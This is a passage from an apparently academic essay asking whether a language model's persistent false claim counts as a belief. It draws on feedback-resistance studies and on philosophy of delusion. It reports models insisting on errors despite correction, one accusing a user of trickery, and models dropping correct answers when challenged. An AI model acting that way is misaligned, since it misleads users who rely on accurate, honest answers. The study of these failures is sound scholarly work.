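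Accuracy improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback. On difficult science questions the gap was 3% to 8%. The researchers had another model sort the errors that remained after ten attempts by Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning. Depending on the test, it classified 63% to 100% of them as failures to use clear and accurate feedback.

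The models' tendency to repeat earlier answers was clearest on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that ruled out each rejected answer would need at most four attempts, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. In another test, the researchers generated 25 answers at a time and removed any the model had already tried. This improved results but did not close the gap.

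Jiang and colleagues looked for other causes. They found that neither a model's initial confidence nor the subject's popularity on Wikipedia predicted which answers would resist correction. The popularity result is evidence against the idea that familiar facts are harder to correct because the model learned them more firmly. Different models also resisted correction on different questions. But ruling out these explanations doesn't establish that earlier answers caused the resistance, and the researchers did not identify a mechanism.

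Withholding the right answer also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may accept that it was wrong and still be unable to find it. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found that small models corrected themselves far more often when given the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B had given wrong answers to 81 trivia questions and kept them when asked again. Telling it the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of these errors, depending on the wording. Some apparent resistance to feedback may therefore be an inability to solve the problem.

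Later results are also more encouraging. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested whether models could repair deliberately damaged answers. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. In real conversations, it raised the larger model's rate from 70% to 89%. These tasks differ too much from competition mathematics for a direct comparison, but the results show that resistance to feedback is far from universal.

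### Internal states that resist instructions

A model might also hold onto a claim because other claims in the context support it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, studied a related effect using the network theory of mental disorders, in which symptoms keep one another going, as when guilt worsens mood, low mood leads to hopelessness, and hopelessness increases the guilt.

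The researchers identified internal features that corresponded to text about 12 symptoms of depression and mania, including guilt, low self-esteem and grandiosity. They then had models answer 30 questions about these symptoms over 50 rounds. For each question, a model saw only its answers to the other 29 from the previous round. For the first 25 rounds, the researchers increased the activity of one feature. Related features also became more active, and many stayed active after the researchers stopped intervening.

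In a separate test, the researchers used prompts that activated either one feature or several together, then instructed the model to respond normally. The instruction reduced the activity less when several features were active, even after they accounted for its initial strength. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but activating several features together weakened the instruction's effect more in these models. Most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters showed the opposite pattern.

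This has only limited bearing on false claims. The models were told to change how they responded, not shown evidence that a statement was false, and the researchers had deliberately induced the states that resisted correction. The 50-round experiment does show that a model's earlier answers can keep a pattern going after its original cause has gone, but not whether a group of false claims would resist factual evidence in the same way. Researchers could test that by placing either one false claim or several mutually supporting ones in the model's earlier replies, then showing it the same evidence against them.

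### Giving the evidence to a fresh copy

The two causal accounts make different predictions about a fresh copy of the model, meaning the same weights in a new conversation. The copy would receive the question $q$ and the evidence $e$, but not the model's earlier claim $c$. Researchers could then compare

$$P(\text{false answer} \mid q, e) \quad \text{with} \quad P(\text{false answer} \mid q, c, e).$$

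If trained expectations cause the error, the fresh copy should misread the evidence too, and both probabilities should be high. If the earlier claim causes it, the fresh copy's probability should be much lower. If both contribute, the difference between the probabilities would measure the effect of the earlier claim. The comparison matters especially when a model acts on its claim, as Claude models did when they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

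Some errors recur in fresh copies of a model, where no earlier conversation could have caused them. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested an open model in 210 separate runs with a question about whether to walk or drive. The right answer was to drive, but 95% of the answers were to walk. Even when the prompt stated that the car was parked in the user's driveway, the model got the question wrong in 85% to 100% of runs.

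Even so, a model can commit to an answer within a single reply. When the instructions required a format that put the chosen action early in the reply, every answer in that experiment was wrong. A fresh copy of the model has no commitments from earlier turns, but it can still make one in its first few words.

When Tran asked the 81 trivia questions again in a new chat, the model corrected none of its errors. Tran had set the model to choose its most probable word at every step, so the same question was almost certain to produce the same answer. The result shows that the errors came from the weights. It doesn't favour trained expectations, because the new chat contained no evidence against the errors and so didn't test how a fresh copy would respond to a correction.

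In experiments that varied the earlier answer, Gemma and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both much more likely to stand by an answer that was already in the conversation. However, the earlier answer often kept Claude from giving up a true claim when a document falsely contradicted it, so a model without this tendency would be easier to mislead.

Removing a model's replies from ordinary conversations has a similar effect. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, examined 729 responses by GPT-5.2 and found that 14% carried over something unsuitable from an earlier reply. Most often, the model continued with its earlier approach after the user had tried to change it. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies in 96 of these cases with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all of them. This was almost inevitable, because the replacement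 removed the material the model had carried over.

Their mathematics experiment is more informative. Users revealed the details of a problem over several turns, and models often settled on a wrong interpretation before they had all the information. Removing the models' earlier replies recovered some of the lost accuracy. The user's messages were identical with and without those replies, so trained expectations about the problem can't explain all of the loss. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) also describes how an early misunderstanding can keep influencing a model after the user has said enough to correct it.

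Reviewing in a new session doesn't always help, though. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in code, documents and scripts. On a score that combined errors found with false alarms avoided, a review in a new session scored 28.6% and one in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new session. But Song had planted the errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude holds onto its own mistakes.

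The most direct test would give a model adequate evidence against its own false answers. Tran came close by showing four models a retrieved sentence after they had given the same wrong answer twice. When the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected 67% to 76% of their errors. Giving the same sentence to fresh copies of the models would show how many of the remaining errors depended on the earlier answers. If the copies got nearly all of those questions right, the main cause would be the models' commitment to what they had already said. If the copies made the same mistakes, the cause would be the models' trained expectations or how they read the sentence.

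## The view that a persistent false claim is a belief

Whatever causes a language model to repeat a false claim, we can also ask whether the model believes it. Philosophers have long argued over the same question about people with delusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most psychologists and psychiatrists hold the doxastic view, that delusions are beliefs. Many philosophers reject this view, and some of the arguments on both sides apply to models too.

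### Why bad beliefs may still be beliefs

Opponents of the doxastic view, which holds that delusions are beliefs, usually point out that people's beliefs normally respond to evidence, fit with their other beliefs and guide their actions, but delusions often don't. For example, one woman said in a single interview that her husband had died four years earlier and that he was a patient in her hospital.

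Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, takes a version of the argument about action from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, who rejects it:

1. A state is a belief only if it guides action in the relevant circumstances.
2. Some delusions do not guide action in the relevant circumstances.
3. So some delusions are not beliefs.

The arguments about evidence and about other beliefs have the same form. Bortolotti (2011), in *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*, replies that they set a standard that ordinary beliefs don't meet either. In premises, the reply is roughly this:

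1. If resisting evidence, clashing with other beliefs or failing to guide action shows that a patient's state is not a belief, it shows the same about anyone's state.
2. Many ordinary prejudices, superstitions and favourite theories have these faults.
3. Prejudices, superstitions and favourite theories are beliefs.
4. So these faults do not show that a state is not a belief.

A researcher who dismisses evidence against their own theory but accepts similar evidence against a rival's is irrational in much the same way as a patient with a stubborn delusion, yet people still say the researcher believes the theory.

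This argument removes a reason to deny that delusions are beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are. To show that, Bortolotti relies on endorsement. People endorse a claim when they assert it with conviction, give reasons for it and act on it where it matters. Most patients endorse their delusions in this way. People who think that spies or aliens are after them may move house several times, change jobs or cut off their families. Someone who merely imagines being chased, as a film audience might, feels afraid for a while but doesn't make such changes.

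Patients can also revise their delusions, though with difficulty. Some philosophers compare a delusion to a visual illusion in which two equal lines look unequal no matter how often one measures them. But Bortolotti points out that therapy can weaken a patient's conviction, and quotes a former patient who worked out a four-step method for questioning and replacing delusions.

When patients don't act on a delusion, Bortolotti suggests that another symptom may be responsible, such as depression or the loss of motivation common in schizophrenia. Dutta objects that this explains why a patient does nothing, but not why a patient does something that makes no sense given the delusion. For example, the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler described a patient who claimed to be the pope but helped to manure the fields.

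Endorsement also depends partly on the disputed standards, because two of its signs are giving reasons for the claim and acting on it. A patient who asserts a delusion with conviction but never acts on it only partly endorses it. Bortolotti accepts that some poorly endorsed delusions are borderline cases, but maintains that typical delusions are beliefs.

### Is there a continuum?

Bortolotti also argues that delusions lie on a continuum with everyday irrational beliefs. Delusions of jealousy, for instance, can be so ordinary in content that clinicians have to look for other symptoms before diagnosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies that found delusion-like ideas in people with no psychiatric illness.

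However, delusions could lie on a continuum with ordinary beliefs and still not be beliefs. A chair with a loose leg is still a chair, but if we kept damaging it a little at a time, we would eventually have only firewood. Delusions tend to resist evidence more than ordinary beliefs do, and they often have several faults at once. An opponent can therefore accept that each fault occurs in ordinary beliefs and still say that a state with all of them to an extreme degree isn't a belief.

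Murphy (2012), in *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions*, agrees with Bortolotti that opponents of the doxastic view set too strict a standard for belief. But he suggests that we call a belief a delusion when our everyday understanding of people cannot explain it, which would set delusions apart from prejudice and wishful thinking. Bortolotti thinks delusions differ from these mainly in how much they harm a person's life.

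The doxastic view doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Bortolotti and Miyazono note that some of its supporters think delusions differ in kind from other beliefs. The reply about double standards requires only the more modest, well-supported claim that ordinary beliefs can have the same faults.

### Rationality and belief

Bortolotti's argument also challenges interpretivism, an influential account of what it is to have beliefs. Noordhof's *Delusion and Doxasticism* traces interpretivism to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Interpretivists hold that we attribute beliefs and desires to make sense of what people do, and that having a belief is nothing more than being someone to whom a fully informed interpreter would attribute it. The interpreter starts from what an ideally rational person would believe and departs from this as little as possible.

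The reason for requiring a believer to be broadly rational is that beliefs and desires explain what someone does only if they are rationally connected to it. For example, "She thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry" explains why a woman picks up an umbrella only if she can connect the belief with the desire.

Interpretivists allow for mistakes, and Dennett compared real people's rationality to a pattern that remains visible through noise. Davidson explained self-deception by dividing the mind into parts that are each fairly rational. This works less well for many delusions, such as the belief that one is dead or that one's spouse is an impostor, because self-deception usually serves a wish and few people want these things to be true.

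It is sometimes hard to say what being rational would involve. *Against Explanatory Minimalism in Psychiatry* discusses an example from the philosopher John Campbell, in which a woman thought that her mother's thoughts entered her mind through raindrops and the air conditioner. Campbell worries that we have no idea how a rational person who accepted this would go on to reason.

Bortolotti would drop the requirement of broad rationality and ask only that a belief be somewhat sensitive to evidence, have some connections to other mental states and have some effect on action. Noordhof objects that this leaves interpreters without clear rules for when to attribute a belief. That is a serious problem if a belief is nothing more than what interpreters attribute.

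Functionalists avoid the problem by defining a belief as an internal state with a certain causal role. Evidence typically produces the state, and the state typically combines with desires to produce action. Because this role is only typical, a state can be a belief even when something prevents its usual effects.

Interpretivists and functionalists can disagree about a patient who insists that the nurses are poisoning the food but eats it anyway. An interpretivist looks for the beliefs and desires that make the most sense of everything the patient says and does. Eating the food counts heavily against a belief that it is poisoned. A functionalist asks whether the patient has a state that would normally lead to refusing the food, and whether something is blocking that effect. If severe apathy is blocking it, the functionalist would say the patient still believes the food is poisoned.

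Bayne and Pacherie's *In Defence of the Doxastic Conception of Delusions* (2005) defends the doxastic view in a similar way against the philosopher Gregory Currie, who argues that delusions are imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. Tumulty, in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, explains that Bayne and Pacherie treat a belief as a cluster of tendencies to act, reason and feel in certain ways. Circumstances can keep a tendency from showing. Someone planning a surprise party may believe it is going well but won't say so in front of the guest of honour. Similarly, patients may avoid acting on a delusion because they know doctors could commit them to a hospital for it.

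Tumulty replies that this defence treats a missing tendency as a blocked one. A man who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may no longer have any tendency to state his beliefs, in which case the vow isn't blocking one. Likewise, if a patient has no tendency to act on a delusion, fear of the hospital can't be what blocks it.

Noordhof thinks a functionalist can still defend the doxastic view, because a patient could spend their whole illness in circumstances that block a belief's normal effects. This is possible, but the same argument could explain away any failure to act, so the defence needs separate evidence that something is blocking the action. For example, if patients don't act because they fear the hospital, they should act on their delusions more often when they think no one will find out.

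*A New Defence of Doxasticism About Delusions* (2018) also defends the view that delusions are beliefs, but it replaces conditions about rationality and behaviour with an account of belief based on conscious thought. In Noordhof's summary, believing something means being ready to judge it true, where judging is a conscious experience. This would make it easier to count delusions as beliefs, but whether a language model had beliefs would then depend on whether it was conscious.

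### Delusions as an unexpected kind of belief

Dutta agrees that delusions are beliefs but thinks that earlier defences of this view explain too little about why delusions resist evidence and sometimes fail to guide action. Dutta first proposes that people can hold beliefs for emotional or practical reasons, without relying on evidence. In an example from the philosopher Susanna Rinard, a man has a 25% chance of surviving an illness, but a 45% chance if he believes that he will survive. If he adopts the belief for that reason, he need not drop it when he reads the statistics again. On Dutta's account, people also hold delusions for reasons other than evidence, but delusions harm them.

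The second part divides beliefs into two compartments. A person defends explicit beliefs in argument and acts on implicit ones without reflection. This gives four possibilities:

| | Acts as if the delusion is true | Acts as if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Defends the delusion** | Delusion in both compartments | Explicit delusion only |
| **Denies the delusion** | Implicit delusion only | No delusion |

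One patient said that CIA agents had surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him, then calmly went out to buy an ice cream. Dutta would say that his delusion was only explicit. Someone who feels that the FBI is following them, but sincerely argues that it isn't, would have a delusion that is only implicit.

The table helps sort cases, but it explains less than it seems to. Dutta defines the compartments by what people defend and what they do, so placing the patient's delusion in the explicit one mostly redescribes his behaviour. The proposal also fits poorly with Dutta's claim that explicit beliefs respond to evidence better than implicit ones, because the ice-cream buyer's delusion is explicit and his accurate belief is implicit. Dutta allows for exceptions, since people can defend beliefs they hold for emotional reasons, but this makes the case the compartments were meant to explain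 an exception to how they usually work.

### From patients to models

If resisting evidence doesn't stop a patient's delusion from being a belief, it doesn't by itself stop a model's false claim from being one either. GPT-Live-1 kept saying that "seventeen" contains three e's, and its persistence alone doesn't show that it didn't believe this. But the comparison with delusions gives no reason to think that it did.

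In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that we can attribute some beliefs to chatbots unless we find a good reason not to, and they respond to two common objections.

One objection is that models fail in ways that a system with real understanding would not. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon says, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most of them know that the ark was Noah's, but the familiar question triggers a familiar answer. A model might likewise understand changed riddles in general and still fail on this one.

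That reply shows only that such an error is compatible with having beliefs. A system with no beliefs could make the same error, so the riddle is weak evidence either way.

The other objection is that a model only predicts the next token, so we don't need beliefs to explain its output. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that explaining a person's behavior by their brain cells doesn't rule out explaining it by their beliefs. "It predicts the next token" also fits any output a model could produce, so we can't use it to predict which answer the model will give. An explanation that refers to beliefs can be more informative. If a model believed that the year was 2024, for instance, we would expect it to miscalculate people's ages and doubt news from 2025.

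Grzankowski and colleagues suggest attributing to language models states such as beliefs and desires, which need not involve consciousness, but being much more cautious about attributing experiences. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, they say a system has an "F-belief" if it has an internal state that represents a claim and plays the causal role of a belief. This definition may leave out much of what human belief involves. A model's answers alone cannot show whether a particular false claim meets even this standard, because that depends on what is happening inside the model.

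### Rules of rationality for models

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, set a stricter condition for belief. They assume that a model's internal states can represent the world, but point out that imaginings do this too. A belief, unlike an imagining, is defective if it is false. For example, if you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, believing that you are is a mistake in a way that imagining it isn't.

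On their account, a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs. The function of its internal states is to help predict text, which they can do even if they represent the world inaccurately. If developers then train the model to be truthful, for example by rewarding answers that human raters judge to be true, the states gain a new function and can count as beliefs. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect.

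Requiring training for truthfulness makes belief depend on a model's history. If two models had identical weights, but only one got them through such training, they would behave the same way, yet only that one could have beliefs. Functionalists would reject that result, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue more generally that anyone who says a mental state requires a certain history has to show why.

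Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim $p$. Ask the model whether $p$ is true, then add up the probabilities of all the ways it could say yes, $as(p)$, and all the ways it could say no, $ds(p)$. The strength of its belief, or credence, is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

Suppose we ask a model whether "seventeen" contains three e's. If it has a 60% chance of saying yes, a 20% chance of saying no and a 20% chance of saying something else, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

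They argue that a model trained for truthfulness ought to have coherent credences. If its credence in a claim is 75%, its credence that the claim is false should be 25%. Suppose it is 45% instead. One standard measure of inaccuracy adds the squared differences between each credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The model scores 0.265 if the claim is true and 0.865 if it is false. Lowering both credences by ten points, to 65% and 35%, reduces the scores to 0.245 and 0.845. The coherent credences are more accurate whether the claim is true or false, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to prefer them.

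However, Hofweber and colleagues don't think that rules for revising beliefs in response to evidence apply to current language models. People get evidence by perceiving the world or by learning from others, and the researchers find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. They discuss how people can change a model's beliefs from outside, through further training or direct editing. On this view, GPT-Live-1 broke no rule for revising beliefs when it ignored Husk's objections. It might still have been incoherent if it believed both that it had spelled out four e's and that the word contained three.

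This seems hasty, because a correction in a conversation can change a model's answers and therefore, by the researchers' formula, its credence. The researchers also count what people learn from one another in conversation as evidence, and a user's correction to a model resembles that.

Hofweber and colleagues' measure also can't be used to determine whether a persistent claim is a belief. A model that always answered yes would get a credence of 100%, whatever its internal states represented. They present the formula as a measure of how strong beliefs are in models that already have them, and note that it wouldn't work for a model that could lie.

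### What a model believes apart from the claim

The main objection to applying Bortolotti's argument to models is that it starts with someone who plainly has many beliefs. A man with Capgras delusion believes that he has a wife, that she used to live with him and that impostors are possible. The only dispute is whether his delusion is also a belief. There is no agreed set of beliefs for a model, so anyone who doubts that GPT-Live-1 believed there were three e's in "seventeen" may equally doubt that it believes Paris is in France.

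Noordhof's discussion of functionalism allows a more exact version of this objection. A state with the causal role of a belief might count as a belief only if it belongs to a mind. In that case, if models don't have minds, their states wouldn't be beliefs even if they worked exactly like beliefs.

One reply is that the objection applies to all of a model's claims, not just those it keeps despite evidence. If a model believes that Paris is in France, then keeping a false claim despite evidence is not by itself a reason to deny that the model believes that claim too. But it is very uncertain whether a model believes even that Paris is in France, and Bortolotti's argument can't settle this.

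Another reply is that the background need not be as rich as a person's. Bortolotti is willing to attribute beliefs to a dog that chases a squirrel up an oak tree. This only partly answers the objection, because the dog still sees the squirrel, wants it and runs after it. A chatbot that can only produce text has much less of this background than a model that searches for information and uses tools to complete a task.

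False claims also differ in how much of what a model says is connected to them. Nothing else in the "seventeen" conversation seems to have depended on the claim that there were three e's. But when Gemini 3 claimed that the year was 2024, it also accused Karpathy of trying to trick it, and in a separate case it treated an article about 2025 as fiction in its reasoning. A belief about the date would help explain both responses, so the case for calling that claim a belief is stronger.

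## The view that a persistent false claim is not a belief

Philosophers who deny that delusions are beliefs usually do so because some patients' behaviour doesn't fit what they say. Their alternative accounts of delusions range from speech without meaning to imaginings that patients mistake for beliefs. Most of these accounts have a counterpart in claims about language models.

### Double bookkeeping

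The psychiatrist Bleuler introduced the term "double bookkeeping" in 1911 for patients who keep a delusional world apart from the everyday one. One of his patients claimed to be the pope but helped to manure the fields, and Bleuler noticed that none of the patients who called themselves generals had ever tried to act according to their rank. *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum* reports the real case of a patient who eats food that he says the nurses have poisoned.

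Elyn Saks, a law professor who has schizophrenia, compared her life to two trains on parallel tracks. One carried her work, her books and her family, and the other the frightening workings of her mind. *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder*, which quotes Saks, notes that the two realities can coexist even when they seem incompatible. Patients often feel no conflict between them, according to *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*. This may explain why many don't look for proof of their delusions or act on them.

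Double bookkeeping, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has called the greatest challenge for the view that delusions are beliefs, supports at most the claim that some delusions are not beliefs. Many patients do act on their delusions. One man who thought he had a second head tried to attack it with an axe, then shot at it, and was hospitalized with gunshot wounds.

A language model would show something similar if it kept stating that the year was 2024 but used 2025 to work out people's ages. This is hard to observe in a short chat, where the model may only repeat the claim. Experimenters have more chances to observe it in models that use tools, where they can compare the model's claims with its actions.

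### Speech without content

The psychiatrist Germán Berrios proposed the most radical alternative, that delusions are "empty speech acts" that only look like beliefs. According to Porcher (2015), in *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?*, Berrios thought that patients who say "I am dead" cannot coherently discuss what they mean or what would follow from it. Other delusions also seem impossible to interpret, such as one patient's claim to be in Boston and Paris at once.

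However, some patients can explain their delusions. Porcher quotes the writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who woke her husband, crying with joy, to tell him that they were both dead and so was the dog. Wang concluded that she was in an afterlife, a second chance she had been given because she had not shown enough compassion in her real life. She became kinder as a result, even to telemarketers. An empty utterance could not have had these implications. Wang may be unusually articulate, but Berrios's claim was about delusions in general.

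Mácha (2026) similarly argues in *Language Without Propositions* that language models represent the meanings of tokens but not propositions, which are what sentences state and what can be true or false. He concludes that truth cannot constrain the models' output in the way that factual writing requires. The output resembles what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. On Mácha's view, though, a model lacks the bullshitter's understanding of the difference between truth and falsehood.

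Mácha uses this to explain why models invent facts. Applied to persistence, it suggests that a model processes a correction as just more text. GPT-Live-1 would withdraw its claim about "seventeen" if such a conversation were likely to continue with a withdrawal, whether or not the user was right. This fits the finding that many models drop correct answers as soon as someone disagrees.

This view is harder to reconcile with Lee's finding that extra room to reason helped Qwen3-4B correct its wrong answers to science questions without making it abandon more of its right ones. The model's own reasoning must have helped it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mácha accepts that statistical patterns often lead to accurate output and could explain the result that way. But if patterns can produce this result, frequent errors are weak evidence that a model lacks propositions, and people, who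 do represent propositions, also get many facts wrong.

A milder view compares a model to a library, which contains the sentence "The Earth is flat" but doesn't believe it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this comparison up to a point. They argue that a model's sentences, even new ones, can have meaning because they inherit it from the people who wrote the training text. But sometimes a model invents a name for something new, and it is unclear what makes the name refer to that thing, since no earlier writer used it that way. They point out that this would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions of its own.

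The library view explains why Gemini 3 would give the year as 2024, since its training text ended in that year. It explains much less well why a model would stick to a number it produced a minute earlier.

### Imagining and role play

In *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, Noordhof explains the appeal of Gregory Currie's view that patients with delusions mistake imaginings for beliefs. Readers of a novel draw conclusions about the story while their beliefs about the real world stay in the background. When those conclusions and beliefs conflict, readers don't have to give up either. If a man only imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife, it makes sense that he goes on living with her and that evidence doesn't change his mind. On Currie's account, he says he believes it because he doesn't notice that he is generating the thought himself.

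The second part of this account has problems. A man who thinks he believes that his wife has gone should be worried about her and puzzled by how badly this supposed belief fits his others. If he isn't, we still need to explain why, and Noordhof points out that someone who thinks the delusion is a belief could give the same explanation. Currie himself accepts that people who think they believe something are likely to end up believing it. It is also unclear why a patient would make this mistake about one imagining and not about many others.

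Some psychologists would also reject the account, but because they think people automatically believe whatever they consider and need further effort to reject it. On this view, a patient cannot merely imagine a delusion. In one experiment, volunteers read statements about an offender, with the false ones in red, and then chose a prison sentence. The average sentence was six years when the false statements made the offender look better and seven when they made the offender look worse. Among volunteers who also had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits, the averages were five and eleven years. Noordhof suggests a simpler explanation, that people trust what they read unless they recognise it as false, and that the distraction made false statements harder to recognise.

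For language models, the closest idea to Currie's is role play. In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose that a chatbot's words are best understood as those of a character the model is playing. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model says it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. If the user regenerates the final reveal several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The model had not settled on an object, even though its character spoke as if it had.

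On this view, the chatbot in the "seventeen" exchange may have been continuing the part of someone defending an answer they have given, a common character in text about arguments. The role-play view also avoids the worst problem with Currie's account. "Yes, I really believe that" would be another of the character's lines, so the model wouldn't have to be wrong about its own states.

The weak point of the comparison is that an actor has a view of the world outside the part. Someone playing Macbeth knows that there is no dagger. If a model also represents the right answer while its character gives the wrong one, it has something like a belief, though not in the claim it is defending. If it has no view outside the role, it is less clear how playing a character who believes the claim differs from believing it. This is a serious difficulty if the model plays the same character in nearly every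 conversation.

**Acceptance** is a related alternative, which the philosopher Keith Frankish has applied to delusions. To accept a claim is to adopt a policy of treating it as true for some purpose, as a lawyer does with a client's innocence. Noordhof objects that a patient has no obvious purpose for accepting something as distressing as being dead. With chatbots, the purpose is often easy to find. A shop's chatbot may keep stating last year's returns policy because its instructions require it. But acceptance doesn't explain why a model would defend a miscount that nobody asked it to make.

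### A state between belief and imagination

Andy Egan, another philosopher, suggests that some delusions are neither beliefs nor imaginings but a mixture, which he calls "bimaginings". A patient with a bimagining might assert something with conviction, as if believing it, without acting on it or revising other beliefs. Egan proposes this because the features we associate with belief don't always occur together. If some states have all of them and others have almost none, there could also be states that have about half.

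The problem is that Egan designed the state to fit the patients. He doesn't specify, for example, when a bimagining should affect a person's emotions or which of their other beliefs it should influence. Ordinary beliefs can also fail to have their usual effects. In an example Noordhof borrows from the philosopher Amy Kind, someone whose partner has just died hears a noise in the next room and thinks for a moment that it is the partner. We would explain this by saying that the news hasn't sunk in yet, and we wouldn't need a new kind of mental state.

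A similar proposal about models would be that a persistent false claim reflects a distinct type of internal state, one that controls what the model says but has little influence on its calculations or use of tools. This would be worth taking seriously if many persistent claims had the same limited effects. A single odd case would not be enough, because one could posit a new type of state to explain any odd case.

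### When the question has no yes-or-no answer

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel also thinks that some delusions fall between belief and its absence, but he doesn't propose a new kind of state. *Mad Belief?* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) begins with an imaginary woman, Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white, a belief caused by a sunset. She says that most pearls are black, and she would never suggest pearls to a friend looking for white jewellery. Schwitzgebel concludes that Daiyu doesn't believe that most pearls are white, because a belief must have at least some of the usual effects of belief.

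We can imagine a series of people between Daiyu and an ordinary believer, each with slightly more of the usual tendencies to speak, act, reason and feel as though most pearls were white. No single step would turn a non-believer into a believer. Schwitzgebel compares "believes" to "tall". If someone asks whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, the most helpful answer may be his height. Similarly, we can describe what a patient says and does about the supposed poison without deciding whether he believes in it.

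Such cases are common outside psychiatry. Porcher recounts Schwitzgebel's example of a teacher who defines a prime number as a positive whole number divisible only by 1 and itself. This definition wrongly includes 1, but the teacher never lists 1 as a prime and denies that it is prime if asked. It is unclear whether she believes that every number fitting her definition is prime. It would be a mistake to call her 50% confident, because she doesn't hesitate when she defines primes or when she says that 1 isn't prime.

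The same mistake is easy to make about models, whose answers can depend heavily on the wording of a prompt, as Fouilhé and colleagues found. Suppose a model affirms a false claim 95% of the time when we ask a plain question, and 5% of the time when we ask it to complete a sentence. If we use both wordings equally often, it will affirm the claim half the time. That looks like complete uncertainty, although the model has a strong tendency with each wording. On Schwitzgebel's view, we should report both figures and not expect a further fact about what the model really believes.

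Bortolotti finds much of this plausible. She objects mainly to a different version of the sliding scale, which treats a state as closer to belief the more rational it is. She sees little advantage in Schwitzgebel's version if we already use "belief" loosely enough to allow for some failures to act on a belief. She also thinks a yes-or-no notion of belief is more practical, because laws and policies often connect what patients believe with their autonomy and responsibility.

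The practical argument is the weaker of the two. As Schwitzgebel says, some of these cases should be hard to judge, and a simple answer could be misleading. Bortolotti herself allows that autonomy might also come in degrees. Her other argument is mostly about how to use the word "belief". Tumulty (2012) shows that it can easily be reversed. If delusions resemble our more irrational everyday convictions, perhaps neither the delusions nor those convictions are really beliefs. Bortolotti and Miyazono reply that such a strict standard would leave us with far fewer beliefs than we normally think we have. Either standard could work for models, as long as we apply the same one to people.

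Noordhof's more substantial objection is that calling something a half-belief doesn't help us predict what the person will do. If a man believes his food is poisoned but is too apathetic to refuse it, we would expect him to refuse it when the apathy lifts. Saying that he half-believes it gives us no such expectation. This seems right, but the in-between description is still appropriate when we have looked for something that blocks the usual effects of a belief and found nothing, since the mixed pattern may then be all there is to report.

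### Results that would count against each account

The view that a persistent false claim is not a belief can easily be made to fit any result. Its supporters can say that a model that repeats the claim is producing empty words, that a model that drops it has changed roles, and that a model that does both on different occasions is somewhere in between. Supporters of the opposing view can likewise always suggest that something prevented a belief from having its usual effects. To be useful, each view has to rule out some results in advance.

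| Account | What it predicts about a persistent false claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty speech | The model doesn't reason consistently from the claim | It draws the right conclusions from the claim in many unfamiliar tasks |
| Role play | A change of character or setting removes the claim without new evidence | The claim survives such changes when the model still has to answer truthfully |
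| Hybrid state | Persistent claims share the same limited set of effects | The effects differ from one claim to the next |
| In-between | Some of the model's tendencies fit the claim and others don't | Nearly all of them fit it, or none do apart from repeating the words |

Gemini 3's mistaken claim in November 2025 that the year was 2024 could have been used to test whether such claims are empty speech. An experimenter could have asked it what age someone born in 1987 would turn that year, and whether a two-year guarantee from June 2023 was still valid. A model that reasoned from 2024 would answer 37 and yes, while the correct answers were 38 and no. Many answers that fit 2024, in tasks that never mentioned the current year, would be strong evidence that the model was reasoning from the claim and not just repeating it.

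Gemini 3's suspicion of Karpathy and its treatment of an article about 2025 as fiction are much weaker evidence, because stories about people who insist on the wrong date probably contain similar responses. A supporter of the empty-speech account could also say that training text explains every inference a model makes. But the account would then predict nothing about persistence, and we would have no reason to prefer it.

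A role-play test has to change the model's character without changing its task. If we ask the model to play someone who knows that the year is 2025, it will say 2025 whatever it believes, just as a person would. A better test would ask for the true answer each time and change only the character who gives it, for example from a confident expert to a modest clerk.

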